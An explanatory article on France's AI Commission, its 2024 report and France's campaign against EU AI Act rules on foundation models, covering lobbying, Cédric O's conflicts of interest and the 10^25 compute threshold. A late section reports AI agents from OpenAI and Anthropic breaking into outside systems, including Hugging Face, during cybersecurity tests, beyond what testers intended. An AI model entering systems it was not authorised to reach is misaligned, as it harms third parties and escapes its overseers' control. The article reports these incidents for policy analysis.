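# France's AI Commission and the EU AI Act: its 2024 report on regulation and the dispute over foundation models

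## The AI Commission and the EU law negotiated while it worked

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission (the AI Commission) was a group of fifteen experts whom the French government appointed in September 2023 to advise it on artificial intelligence. On 13 March 2024, it gave President Emmanuel Macron a report with 25 recommendations, most of them about training, money, data and computing power, and a few about regulation. During the same months, the European Union was settling the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Foundation models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were among the most contested subjects in those talks. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in a non-paper, an informal position document, proposing that the makers of such models regulate themselves through a code of conduct.

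While the EU law was being negotiated, the French government wanted lighter rules. It had picked the AI Commission's experts, some of whom worked for companies that the rules would bind. The AI Commission is separate from the European Commission, the EU executive that proposed the AI Act and now enforces its rules on foundation models.

### The fifteen experts and their brief

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne installed the group, first called the generative AI committee, on 19 September 2023, three weeks after promising it at a gathering of French employers. She gave the members six months to propose concrete ways to adapt the 2018 national AI strategy, according to the press release, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023). Borne's office listed regulation among the tasks ahead, alongside training and investment, and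 had in mind rules suited to each sector that would protect people from abuses. The release does not mention the AI Act.

Borne named two co-chairs: Philippe Aghion, an innovation economist and professor at the Collège de France, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Three of the other thirteen members worked for companies that build foundation models: Arthur Mensch, founder of the Paris start-up Mistral AI; Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta; and Joëlle Barral, a scientific director at Google. Cédric O was listed as a consultant and former secretary of state for digital affairs. Bernard Charlès ran the software company Dassault Systèmes, and Nozha Boujemaa worked at the sports retailer Decathlon and co-chaired the OECD's group of AI experts.

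Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor, advised the culture ministry on literary and artistic property, and Franca Salis-Madinier was a national secretary of CFDT Cadres, the managers' branch of the CFDT trade union. The remaining members were Isabelle Ryl, director of the Paris research institute PRAIRIE; the computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux; Luc Julia, a specialist in generative AI; Gilles Babinet, chair of the National Digital Council; and Martin Tisné, co-founder of the Open Government Partnership. All fifteen served in a personal capacity, so Mensch did not formally represent Mistral, nor Salis-Madinier her union, but some members were still accused of a conflict of interest.

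Members and their fifteen rapporteurs met on Fridays at the Collège de France, holding 23 plenary sessions. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI: Our ambition for France* (2024) reports 600 hearings with experts and interested parties, and 7,000 contributors through Agora, the government's consultation app. Two weeks after the report was delivered, Bouverot told French parliamentarians that the commission had heard more than 600 people, according to OPECST's record of the session, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). That would be easier to fit into 25 weeks than 600 separate hearings.

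The AI Commission says it chose its programme freely and drew up its conclusions "independently of the executive and legislative powers". The prime minister chose its members and set its task, so that claim can apply only to the six months of work. The members describe the text as a "majority consensus" to which they gave their general approval, so readers cannot safely infer that Mensch, Bensamoun and Salis-Madinier each agreed with every sentence, least of all on questions such as copyright, where a model developer and a copyright scholar have different starting positions.

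### A law built around uses

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, and require transparency for some low-risk ones. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that no more than 5 to 15 per cent of applications would be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December 2023 agreement. The proposal was modelled on European product-safety law, with the provider of an AI system in place of the manufacturer. The AI Commission gives the example of an X-ray machine that contains AI. The machine is primarily medical equipment, so its maker must give the same safety guarantees as the maker of any other X-ray machine.

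Foundation models fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. A developer trains such a model on a very large amount of data, and other companies then adapt it to many tasks, from drafting letters to screening job applicants. The vocabulary changed during the negotiations, and the final law uses the term general-purpose AI models. It defines one as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market.

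When a hospital or an employer uses a high-risk system built on another company's model, the European Commission's 2021 approach put the duties on the provider of the finished system. Suppliers of pre-trained models had only to cooperate "as appropriate". The Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, built for one job such as classifying images, whose makers could give the next company in the chain whatever information it needed.

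### From the French presidency to the December deal

The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, changes its presidency every six months, and three successive presidencies treated general-purpose AI differently. Slovenia's draft explicitly excluded it. France held the presidency in the first half of 2022, and its draft added a title on general-purpose AI systems and extended some of the high-risk duties to their providers where the systems served high-risk purposes.

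That seems at odds with the French position of late 2023, but the contrast has limited significance because a presidency drafts on behalf of all the member states. The 2022 text was also narrower than what came later, since it covered systems in high-risk settings but not the underlying model.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. It kept the French extension but left the details to a later implementing act because the member states increasingly disagreed about them. Providers could also avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of use. ChatGPT had come out days earlier, and by January it had more than 100 million users.

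The European Parliament was slower, so it had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 proposed rules for the models themselves. Developers of foundation models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and basic rights, the environment, and democratic and legal institutions. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI, design their models to prevent illegal output, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data.

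The two institutions had to reconcile these texts in a trilogue, a closed three-way negotiation with the European Commission. On 28 November 2023, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, sent the other governments a compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Its first tier of duties would require every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate and document the model, respect copyright law and make AI-generated content detectable. A second tier would apply to models with "systemic risk", defined as those that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Spain described the obligations as "very limited" and asked the other governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models.

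Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. They kept the two tiers and the idea of codes of practice, but the final law is stricter than the Spanish draft in some ways and looser in others. The computing threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, so more models fall into the stricter tier. The European Commission now considers the number of business users when it designates a model. Evaluation, previously a general duty, is now required only of providers in the upper tier. Negotiators settled the open-source question with a partial exemption.

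### What providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated official text:

- They keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- They give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations.
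- They adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- They publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content on which they trained the model.

Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model and they publish its weights (the numerical values set in training), its architecture and information on its use. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the exemption applies only to models released without monetisation, so a company that charges for access cannot rely on it.

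Providers of models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption and take on further duties, listed in *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the AI Act. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

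Providers in either tier may use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not follow the code must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties. The code of conduct in the non-paper was legally different because it would have replaced statutory duties on the models with self-regulation.

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" narrowly, as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread along the chain of companies that use them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The AI Commission uses the term more loosely, for example to describe a few countries or companies gaining control of the technology.

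### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Lawmakers needed a test that a company could apply before anyone had seen what its model could do, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in the upper tier, once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations such as one addition or multiplication). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue at the same time that the model does not present systemic risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

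For a common type of language model, the dense transformer, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments into which developers cut text). The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass that corrects the parameters takes about four more.

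Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23

This is about a twelfth of the threshold. The model would still normally count as general-purpose, since the European Commission's indicative line for that is 10^23 operations together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider would have the basic duties only. Now take 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

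6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is above the threshold, so its provider has the full set of duties. It would have been below the 10^26 computing threshold in the Spanish draft.

A smaller model can take more computation to train than a larger one. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more than one with 3.8 billion because its developers trained it on eleven times as many tokens. The formula gives only part of the official count. Providers must also include the computing they spend on fine-tuning and on generating non-public synthetic data, even data they later discard, but may leave out safety evaluations and failed experiments. Their estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent.

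The threshold is a crude measure of danger, and the European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted that the threshold would lose its value as developers got better results from less computation. Lawmakers allowed for this by requiring the European Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary. The figure was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that amendments to the AI Act took effect that day.

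### Two calendars

The AI Commission delivered its report three months after the December 2023 deal on foundation models. The text reflects this timing, as a footnote cites the February 2024 vote in Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, and a later passage calls the regulation "in the process of being adopted". The report therefore could not influence the deal, whatever individual members did in the meantime. It could still affect how France and the EU applied the law, and one of its 25 recommendations concerns how to apply the transparency duties. On the day the report was delivered, the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as Euronews (2024) reported.

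| Date | AI Commission | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Not yet in existence | Parliament adopts its position on foundation models |
| 19 September 2023 | Borne installs the fifteen members | Trilogue negotiations under way |
| 28 November 2023 | Hearings and weekly plenaries | Spain circulates the two-tier compromise |
| 8 December 2023 | Work continues | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
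| February 2024 | Report still in preparation | Member states' ambassadors endorse the text |
| 13 March 2024 | Delivers its report to the president | Parliament approves the law |
| 1 August 2024 | Mandate complete | The law enters into force |

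## France's case for lighter rules on foundation models, and the AI Commission members who joined the debate

France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper on 18 November 2023, less than three weeks before the trilogue planned for 6 December. The AI Commission was then two months into its work. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments had already distanced themselves from the Spanish presidency's approach. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that by 10 November, mounting opposition from France, backed by Germany and Italy, had put the whole law at risk. A European Parliament official speaking to Euractiv called the non-paper "a declaration of war".

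### What the three governments proposed

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) supported the AI Act as a whole but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. The three governments argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", so they wanted the law to distinguish between a model and a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, that runs on it. They accepted rules for the system but proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the model. They also rejected any two-tier approach.

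The mandatory element was the model card, in which a developer describes how a model works, what it can do and where it falls short. The governments said a card might include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming (adversarial testing). These examples came from what developers were already publishing, so a company that followed good practice would have had little to add. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and it would publish suspected violations.

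Any sanctions would come only after an observation period, whose length the governments left open. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during that period and did not correct reported breaches, the EU could set up a system of sanctions, after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. Until then, a company would have had to publish a model card but could not have been fined for refusing. The governments mentioned only transparency here, so neglecting the security part of the code would not have started the process.

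### The government's reasons

The legal part of the French case had a precedent in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which was built around uses of AI. A rule on models binds the developer before anyone knows what the model will do. Cédric O, the former digital minister who sat on the AI Commission, still defended this view under oath in May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he complained that a threshold based on training compute treats a weather service's model for studying clouds like one that recommends cat videos. Borrowing a comparison from Luc Julia, another member of the AI Commission, he said that no law regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

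O also told the deputies that developers must seek authorisation above a certain level of training compute. That overstates the burden, because the AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission.

Ministers put more weight on sovereignty. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, told senators on 20 December 2023 that Europe had fallen behind the American technology giants and needed a head start in AI to escape their hold. He argued that technological domination comes before economic and political domination, and that AI designed by Europe on its own principles would protect Europeans best. He denied that France was hostile to regulation and pointed to the demanding rules it had defended for cloud services, social networks and online marketplaces (Sénat, 2023).

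The third argument was about unequal burdens, and companies made it more fully than ministers did. O helped initiate an open letter from 150 European companies, which warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and of a productivity gap with the United States. According to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, he also wrote that the proposed rules amounted to a ban on European language models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive and also a member of the AI Commission, was still making the argument in 2026. He maintains in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) that regulation favours large firms because only they can absorb the cost, and that it will put off would-be founders, who will go to the United States.

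This last argument fits badly with France's opposition to a two-tier system. Tiers would have spared small developers, since in December 2023 hardly any model outside the largest American companies came near the upper tier. O answered in 2026 that training very powerful models will become easier, so small companies will reach the upper tier too. He would have preferred strict duties for risky fields of use, or for companies with very many users, as in the EU's law on online platforms. The industry group DigitalEurope (2023) and its co-signatories objected to tiers for a different reason, arguing in a joint letter of 23 November that nobody can measure whether a model is "very capable" or "high-impact".

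### The researchers' objections

Nine days after the non-paper, fourteen AI specialists responded to it in *Le Monde*. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and their co-signatories (2023) argued that the French position would hurt the industry it was meant to help. They wrote that foundation models are unreliable and that even their designers do not understand exactly how they work. If the law bound only the companies that build products on these models, those companies would be held responsible for faults that came with the model, and its maker would not. The signatories had in mind French and European firms in aeronautics, cars, health and energy, whose reputation rests on controlling critical functions.

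A recruitment company that builds a screening tool on someone else's model might learn from the model card that the model rates some groups of applicants unfairly. The company could then test its tool, add filters or choose another supplier, but it could not retrain the model. The non-paper would have given companies that build on a model more information about it, without requiring the developer to fix anything.

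Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, put the same point in economic terms two days after the December deal. *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) compared correcting an error a thousand times in deployment with correcting it once in the model. This is the "least-cost avoider" argument, which holds that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker also cited a study by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which put expected compliance costs at roughly 1 per cent of total development costs for models trained with about 10^24 operations. That weakens the claim that the rules would shut European developers out. It is less relevant to a newcomer with a small model, for whom any fixed cost is a larger share of the budget.

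The specialists in *Le Monde* also doubted that a code would bind anyone. They described it as voluntary, which was not quite what the governments had proposed, though without penalties the difference would have been small in practice. They thought that complying with a law would give Europe's new developers a label of trust at home and abroad. On 28 November, other AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that an AI Act without foundation models would be a historic failure.

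The two sides disagreed about how much of the danger comes from the model itself and how much from its use. If the danger depends almost entirely on use, the French position follows, and rules on models are a burden with little benefit. If a model carries faults or dangerous abilities into every product built on it, the developer has to deal with them before release, because nobody else can. Hacker thought this applied even to models well below the negotiators' threshold, because they already posed safety and cybersecurity risks.

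### The AI Commission and its members

The AI Commission did not sign the non-paper. Neither the Senate debate of 20 December nor Corporate Europe Observatory's accounts of the lobbying attribute a position on the AI Act to it as a body. It published its collective views only in its report, after the deal.

AI Commission members O and Mensch both argued publicly about the law, and both had a stake in Mistral. Two other members worked for companies that were lobbying hard. Meta, Yann LeCun's employer, sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles. Google, where Joëlle Barral was a scientific director, asked negotiators in October 2023 to reject the upper tier. Corporate Europe Observatory documents these as company positions, which are poor evidence of what LeCun or Barral argued inside the AI Commission.

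There is second-hand evidence of discomfort within the AI Commission. Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said that O's financial gains from Mistral were causing "shock" among its members, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023), but she names nobody who objected in the quoted remarks. She also told the Senate that O and other members were accusing the CNIL, France's data protection authority, of holding back innovation. That accusation concerns a different law, but it suggests that at least some members were generally impatient with regulators.

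### Cédric O and Mistral

O advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy before becoming secretary of state in March 2019. He left the government in May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the chair of the 2026 parliamentary inquiry. He was therefore advising both the government on AI and a company that the AI Act would regulate for nearly all of the AI Commission's existence.

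Morin-Desailly, a centrist, raised this in the Senate on 20 December 2023. She accused O of shaping the French position to weaken the law, and of serving American giants in doing so, since American interests were well represented among Mistral's investors. She asked how a former minister with such interests could sit on a body meant to inform public policy. Barrot replied that checking former ministers was the job of the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP). He denied that private interests had dictated France's position and said that the government had listened to everyone and followed the general interest. His reply did not resolve her question about O's seat on the AI Commission.

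What HATVP had actually decided is narrower than critics have suggested. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that the authority had forbidden O to lobby former government colleagues or to own shares in technology companies. The decision itself, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), allowed him to open a consultancy on several conditions:

- He could not work for, advise or invest in a company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped to take decisions about as a minister in the previous three years, or in a firm closely tied to one.
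- He could not lobby the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local authorities and digital affairs, or work for them, until 20 May 2025.
- He could not lobby serving ministers who had been in government with him, or certain former ministerial staff, for three years after their working relationship had ended.

HATVP also suggested that he consult it before taking a client or a stake in the digital sector.

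Mistral did not exist while O was a minister, so he cannot have taken decisions about it, and the ban on shareholdings does not obviously apply. HATVP had reached the opposite result over Atos, a large French digital services group. Its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) barred him from the board because his office had advised on state subsidies to the group.

More specifically, Morin-Desailly accused O of never declaring Mistral to HATVP. The 2022 decision covered only the activity he had described, and he had to apply again for any new professional activity within three years. The accusation therefore rests largely on whether co-founding Mistral through an approved consultancy counted as a new activity. The lobbying conditions are also open to interpretation. They list ministers, their staff and their ministries, but not the president or the EU institutions, and they do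 not cover a seat on an advisory body that the prime minister herself had offered.

HATVP confirmed in mid-2024 that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). That July, it cleared him to join the board of another company, Solocal, under similar limits on lobbying. Its decision, *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024), does not mention Mistral. In February 2026, a deputy asked HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, about a former digital minister turned AI lobbyist, without naming him. Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether HATVP could enforce the conditions it sets, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026). He conceded a weakness in the system but did not find that O had broken a rule.

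Critics also accuse O of changing his mind when his interests changed. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts this with his later campaign and points to the €23 million that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him. O testified in 2026 that his positions had not moved "one iota", and that the provisions he opposed had entered the talks only in September 2023. That date is wrong, since the European Parliament had adopted its rules for foundation models that June. The rest of his defence is more plausible. When he spoke in New York, the draft law mostly covered uses of AI, and in 2026 he still wanted tougher rules for some uses, including AI products for children, which his new company sells. Wanting strict rules on uses is consistent with wanting none on models. The 2022 remark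 therefore does not show that he changed his position for money, though it does not rule out a conflict of interest either.

### Access, influence and Microsoft

Mistral had 22 employees and was just over two months old when its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the European Commission's digital department. Macron also hosted people from Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, for dinner at the Élysée. Afterwards, Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state act on it the next.

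Polu's message is the closest thing to direct evidence of influence in Corporate Europe Observatory's account. But Polu did not work for Mistral, and the quoted words do not identify the announcement, which may not have concerned the AI Act.

The similarity between the industry's arguments and the French government's is weak evidence that lobbying determined France's position. In March 2023, Microsoft asked the European Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not [...] the technology", and fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe asked for much the same. The non-paper contains almost the same phrase, but the original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had already taken this approach in substance. The French government also had its own reasons to adopt it, since it hoped to build a national champion. Germany, home of the start-up Aleph Alpha, took the same position. Lobbying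 probably strengthened a view that already suited the French government. Nobody has shown whether France would have taken a different position without Cédric O.

The sovereignty argument weakened in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft was to invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The investment was small compared with the €105 million Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding, so it hardly gave Microsoft control. But the company France had presented as a way out of dependence on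 American technology would rely on an American cloud, and governments had negotiated the AI Act without knowing it was in talks to do so.

### What France obtained

By 1 December France was more isolated than the non-paper suggested. At a meeting of EU ambassadors that day, it kept insisting on "regulated self-regulation" while other countries were more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Spain was confident that it could get France, Germany and Italy to support the Council's mandate again. The table compares the demands in the non-paper with the law adopted in 2024.

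| French demand | Adopted law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No statutory duties on models | Duties for all providers, with a partial exemption for open models | Lost |
| No two-tier approach | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Lost |
| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties | Codes of practice as one way to prove compliance with legal duties | Partly won |
| Model cards as the only mandatory element | Similar documentation, plus a copyright policy and a summary of training content | Partly won |
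| No sanctions until an observation period and an impact assessment | Fines written into the law, but applicable a year later than the duties | Partly won |
| A body to help with guidelines and check model cards | The AI Office, with powers of enforcement | Won, in a stronger form |

France lost on the principle but kept some of the mechanisms it wanted, and the Spanish compromise of 28 November shows how. According to the Council of the European Union document, the text took account of the "most recent feedback from the delegations". It keeps model cards only in a footnote calling for a recital on the possibility of using them.

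France looks more successful if the final rules are compared with the European Parliament's text of June 2023. Parliament had wanted to require developers to reduce harm and involve independent experts, but most avoided those duties and faced only a basic tier of rules that Hacker called "extremely toothless". Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final version was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral, but he still objected to any duty to disclose trade secrets.

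Twelve days after the December deal, Barrot told the Senate that discussions were continuing and that France would use them to protect Europe's capacity to innovate, while Morin-Desailly pressed him to protect the creative sector and the media. France gained little of substance after that. Hacker's summary of 10 December already included the computing threshold and most of the duties in both tiers, and these remained in the text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed in February.

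## The points in dispute and the evidence since 2024

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Until then, it could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Four months of enforcement is too short a time to judge the law's effects, but some of the predictions from 2023 can already be compared with what happened.

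### The cost to European developers

Cédric O had warned that obligations on models would amount to a ban on European models, while supporters of the obligations expected only a small cost.

Philippe Aghion, the AI Commission's co-chair, had already measured how another kind of French regulation affects innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), which he wrote with Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses the many extra obligations that French firms take on once they have 50 employees, such as setting up a works council. These obligations give a firm with 48 employees a reason to delay an invention that it expects to make it grow.

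The three economists found that the share of firms filing patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. They also found that firms usually patent more when their export markets grow, but that those just under the threshold responded much less. Using a growth model fitted to the data, they estimated that the rules work like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5 to 6 per cent.

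This is good evidence that a legal threshold can discourage innovation, but the figure does not apply to AI. The labour rules penalise growth, while the AI Act's basic duties apply to model providers of any size and so make it more expensive to enter the market. Only the upper tier, at 10^25 operations, resembles the 50-employee threshold, and there the developer decides how much computing power each model gets. The AI Act also applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including foreign competitors, whom the labour rules do not cover. The economists also found that regulation reduced minor inventions but had little effect on major ones. If a new foundation model counts as a major invention, the study supports the French government's case less than the headline figure suggests.

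Estimates of compliance costs are scarce. Besides the 1 per cent of development costs that Hacker cited, the European Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk application worth €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent of its price. The two percentages have different bases and can be compared only loosely, but they do not suggest that rules on models cost more than the rules on uses that France preferred. Both estimates predate the code of practice and exclude any work it adds.

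An average is a poor guide to a newcomer's costs. If documentation and legal advice cost €500,000 for any model, they would take up 1 per cent of a €50 million budget but 10 per cent of a €5 million one. The maximum fine can also be proportionally larger for smaller companies. It is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15 per cent of it.

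### Mistral under the rules

Mistral signed the code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported that Google and OpenAI also agreed to sign, while Meta refused, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. In September 2025, a month after the duties began to apply, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral that valued the company at €11.7 billion. Mistral released the open model Mistral Large 3 that December.

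It is less clear which of Mistral's models pass the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so by the European Commission's rule of thumb it would have crossed the threshold if it was trained on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, has estimated the model's total at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Even if that is right, providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

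Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for any one token, and the smaller number goes into the formula. The model would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which would have taken a little over three months to perform that many operations if they ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. On these figures, the model could be above or below the threshold.

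Mistral AI's demands have become more technical since 2023. In a white paper on European AI, it asks the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and its laws on data, platforms and cybersecurity, and to apply new rules only once their standards and guidelines exist. It also wants the EU to define the systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose models and to let developers of these models use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. None of the eight changes it lists for EU digital law would abolish the duties on models. Other companies want more. An industry group quoted in a November 2025 news report on Youboox complained that the European Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

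Mistral's record refutes the prediction of a ban, but it cannot show whether the duties slowed the company down, since nobody can observe the same company without them. Investors were putting large sums into AI everywhere in 2025, and European customers had political reasons to look for a supplier outside the United States. Mistral also faced no risk of a fine throughout the first year of the duties. Comparing Mistral with American developers would not isolate the effect either, because they have the same duties when they sell in Europe.

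Developers' own accounts of what they spend on compliance would be better evidence. Another sign would be a cluster of models trained with just under 10^25 operations, similar to the shortfall in patents among firms with just under 50 employees. But so few European developers are near the compute threshold that such a cluster might be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Danger before there is a product

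The independent evaluator METR described in August 2026 how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had entered outside systems in four cases during tests. These incidents bear on the non-paper's claim that the risks lie in applications, which implies that a model not yet built into a product should do little harm.

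The test conditions were unusual. The tests were exercises in attacking computer systems, and in Anthropic's cases the testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Someone who holds the French view could add that running such a test is a use of the model, and that the laboratory is the user.

That reply has some merit, but it abandons much of the original position. If a developer's own testing counts as a use, the law has to apply to developers before they sell anything, which is what the three governments wanted to avoid. Chatelain's point that a hammer does not decide where to strike also looks stronger than it did in May, because OpenAI chose to run the test but did not choose Hugging Face as the target.

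The AI Act may not fit these cases well either, because it leaves out models still in research. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it is unclear whether the law covers a model that escapes its test environment. In August, the European Commission had described its rules in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) as addressing the risk of "AI acting outside human control". The law's coverage may depend largely on whether the model was already on sale in Europe.

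Incidents in ordinary use would be stronger evidence than incidents in tests. If customers' agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, it would be very hard to argue that the danger comes from the application. If the break-ins stopped once laboratories isolated their tests properly, that would support rules on laboratory security more than rules on what a model can do.

Lawmakers have meanwhile stopped treating the two approaches as alternatives. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban addresses a particular use of AI, but it also covers how systems are built. A provider can break it without intending such images if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or interface make them a foreseeable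 result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

### Open models and biological weapons

The AI Commission defended open models partly by citing a study from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest gave twelve small teams seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

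In March 2024 this was among the best evidence available, but the study was small, used models from 2023, and did not compare open models with closed ones. Mouton and his colleagues tested planning, so they could not determine whether a model would help someone carry out laboratory work.

Later results are mixed. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) tested expert virologists and AI models on difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. The experts answered about 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons.

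However, knowing the answer does not mean being able to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI and 7 per cent of those without it completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

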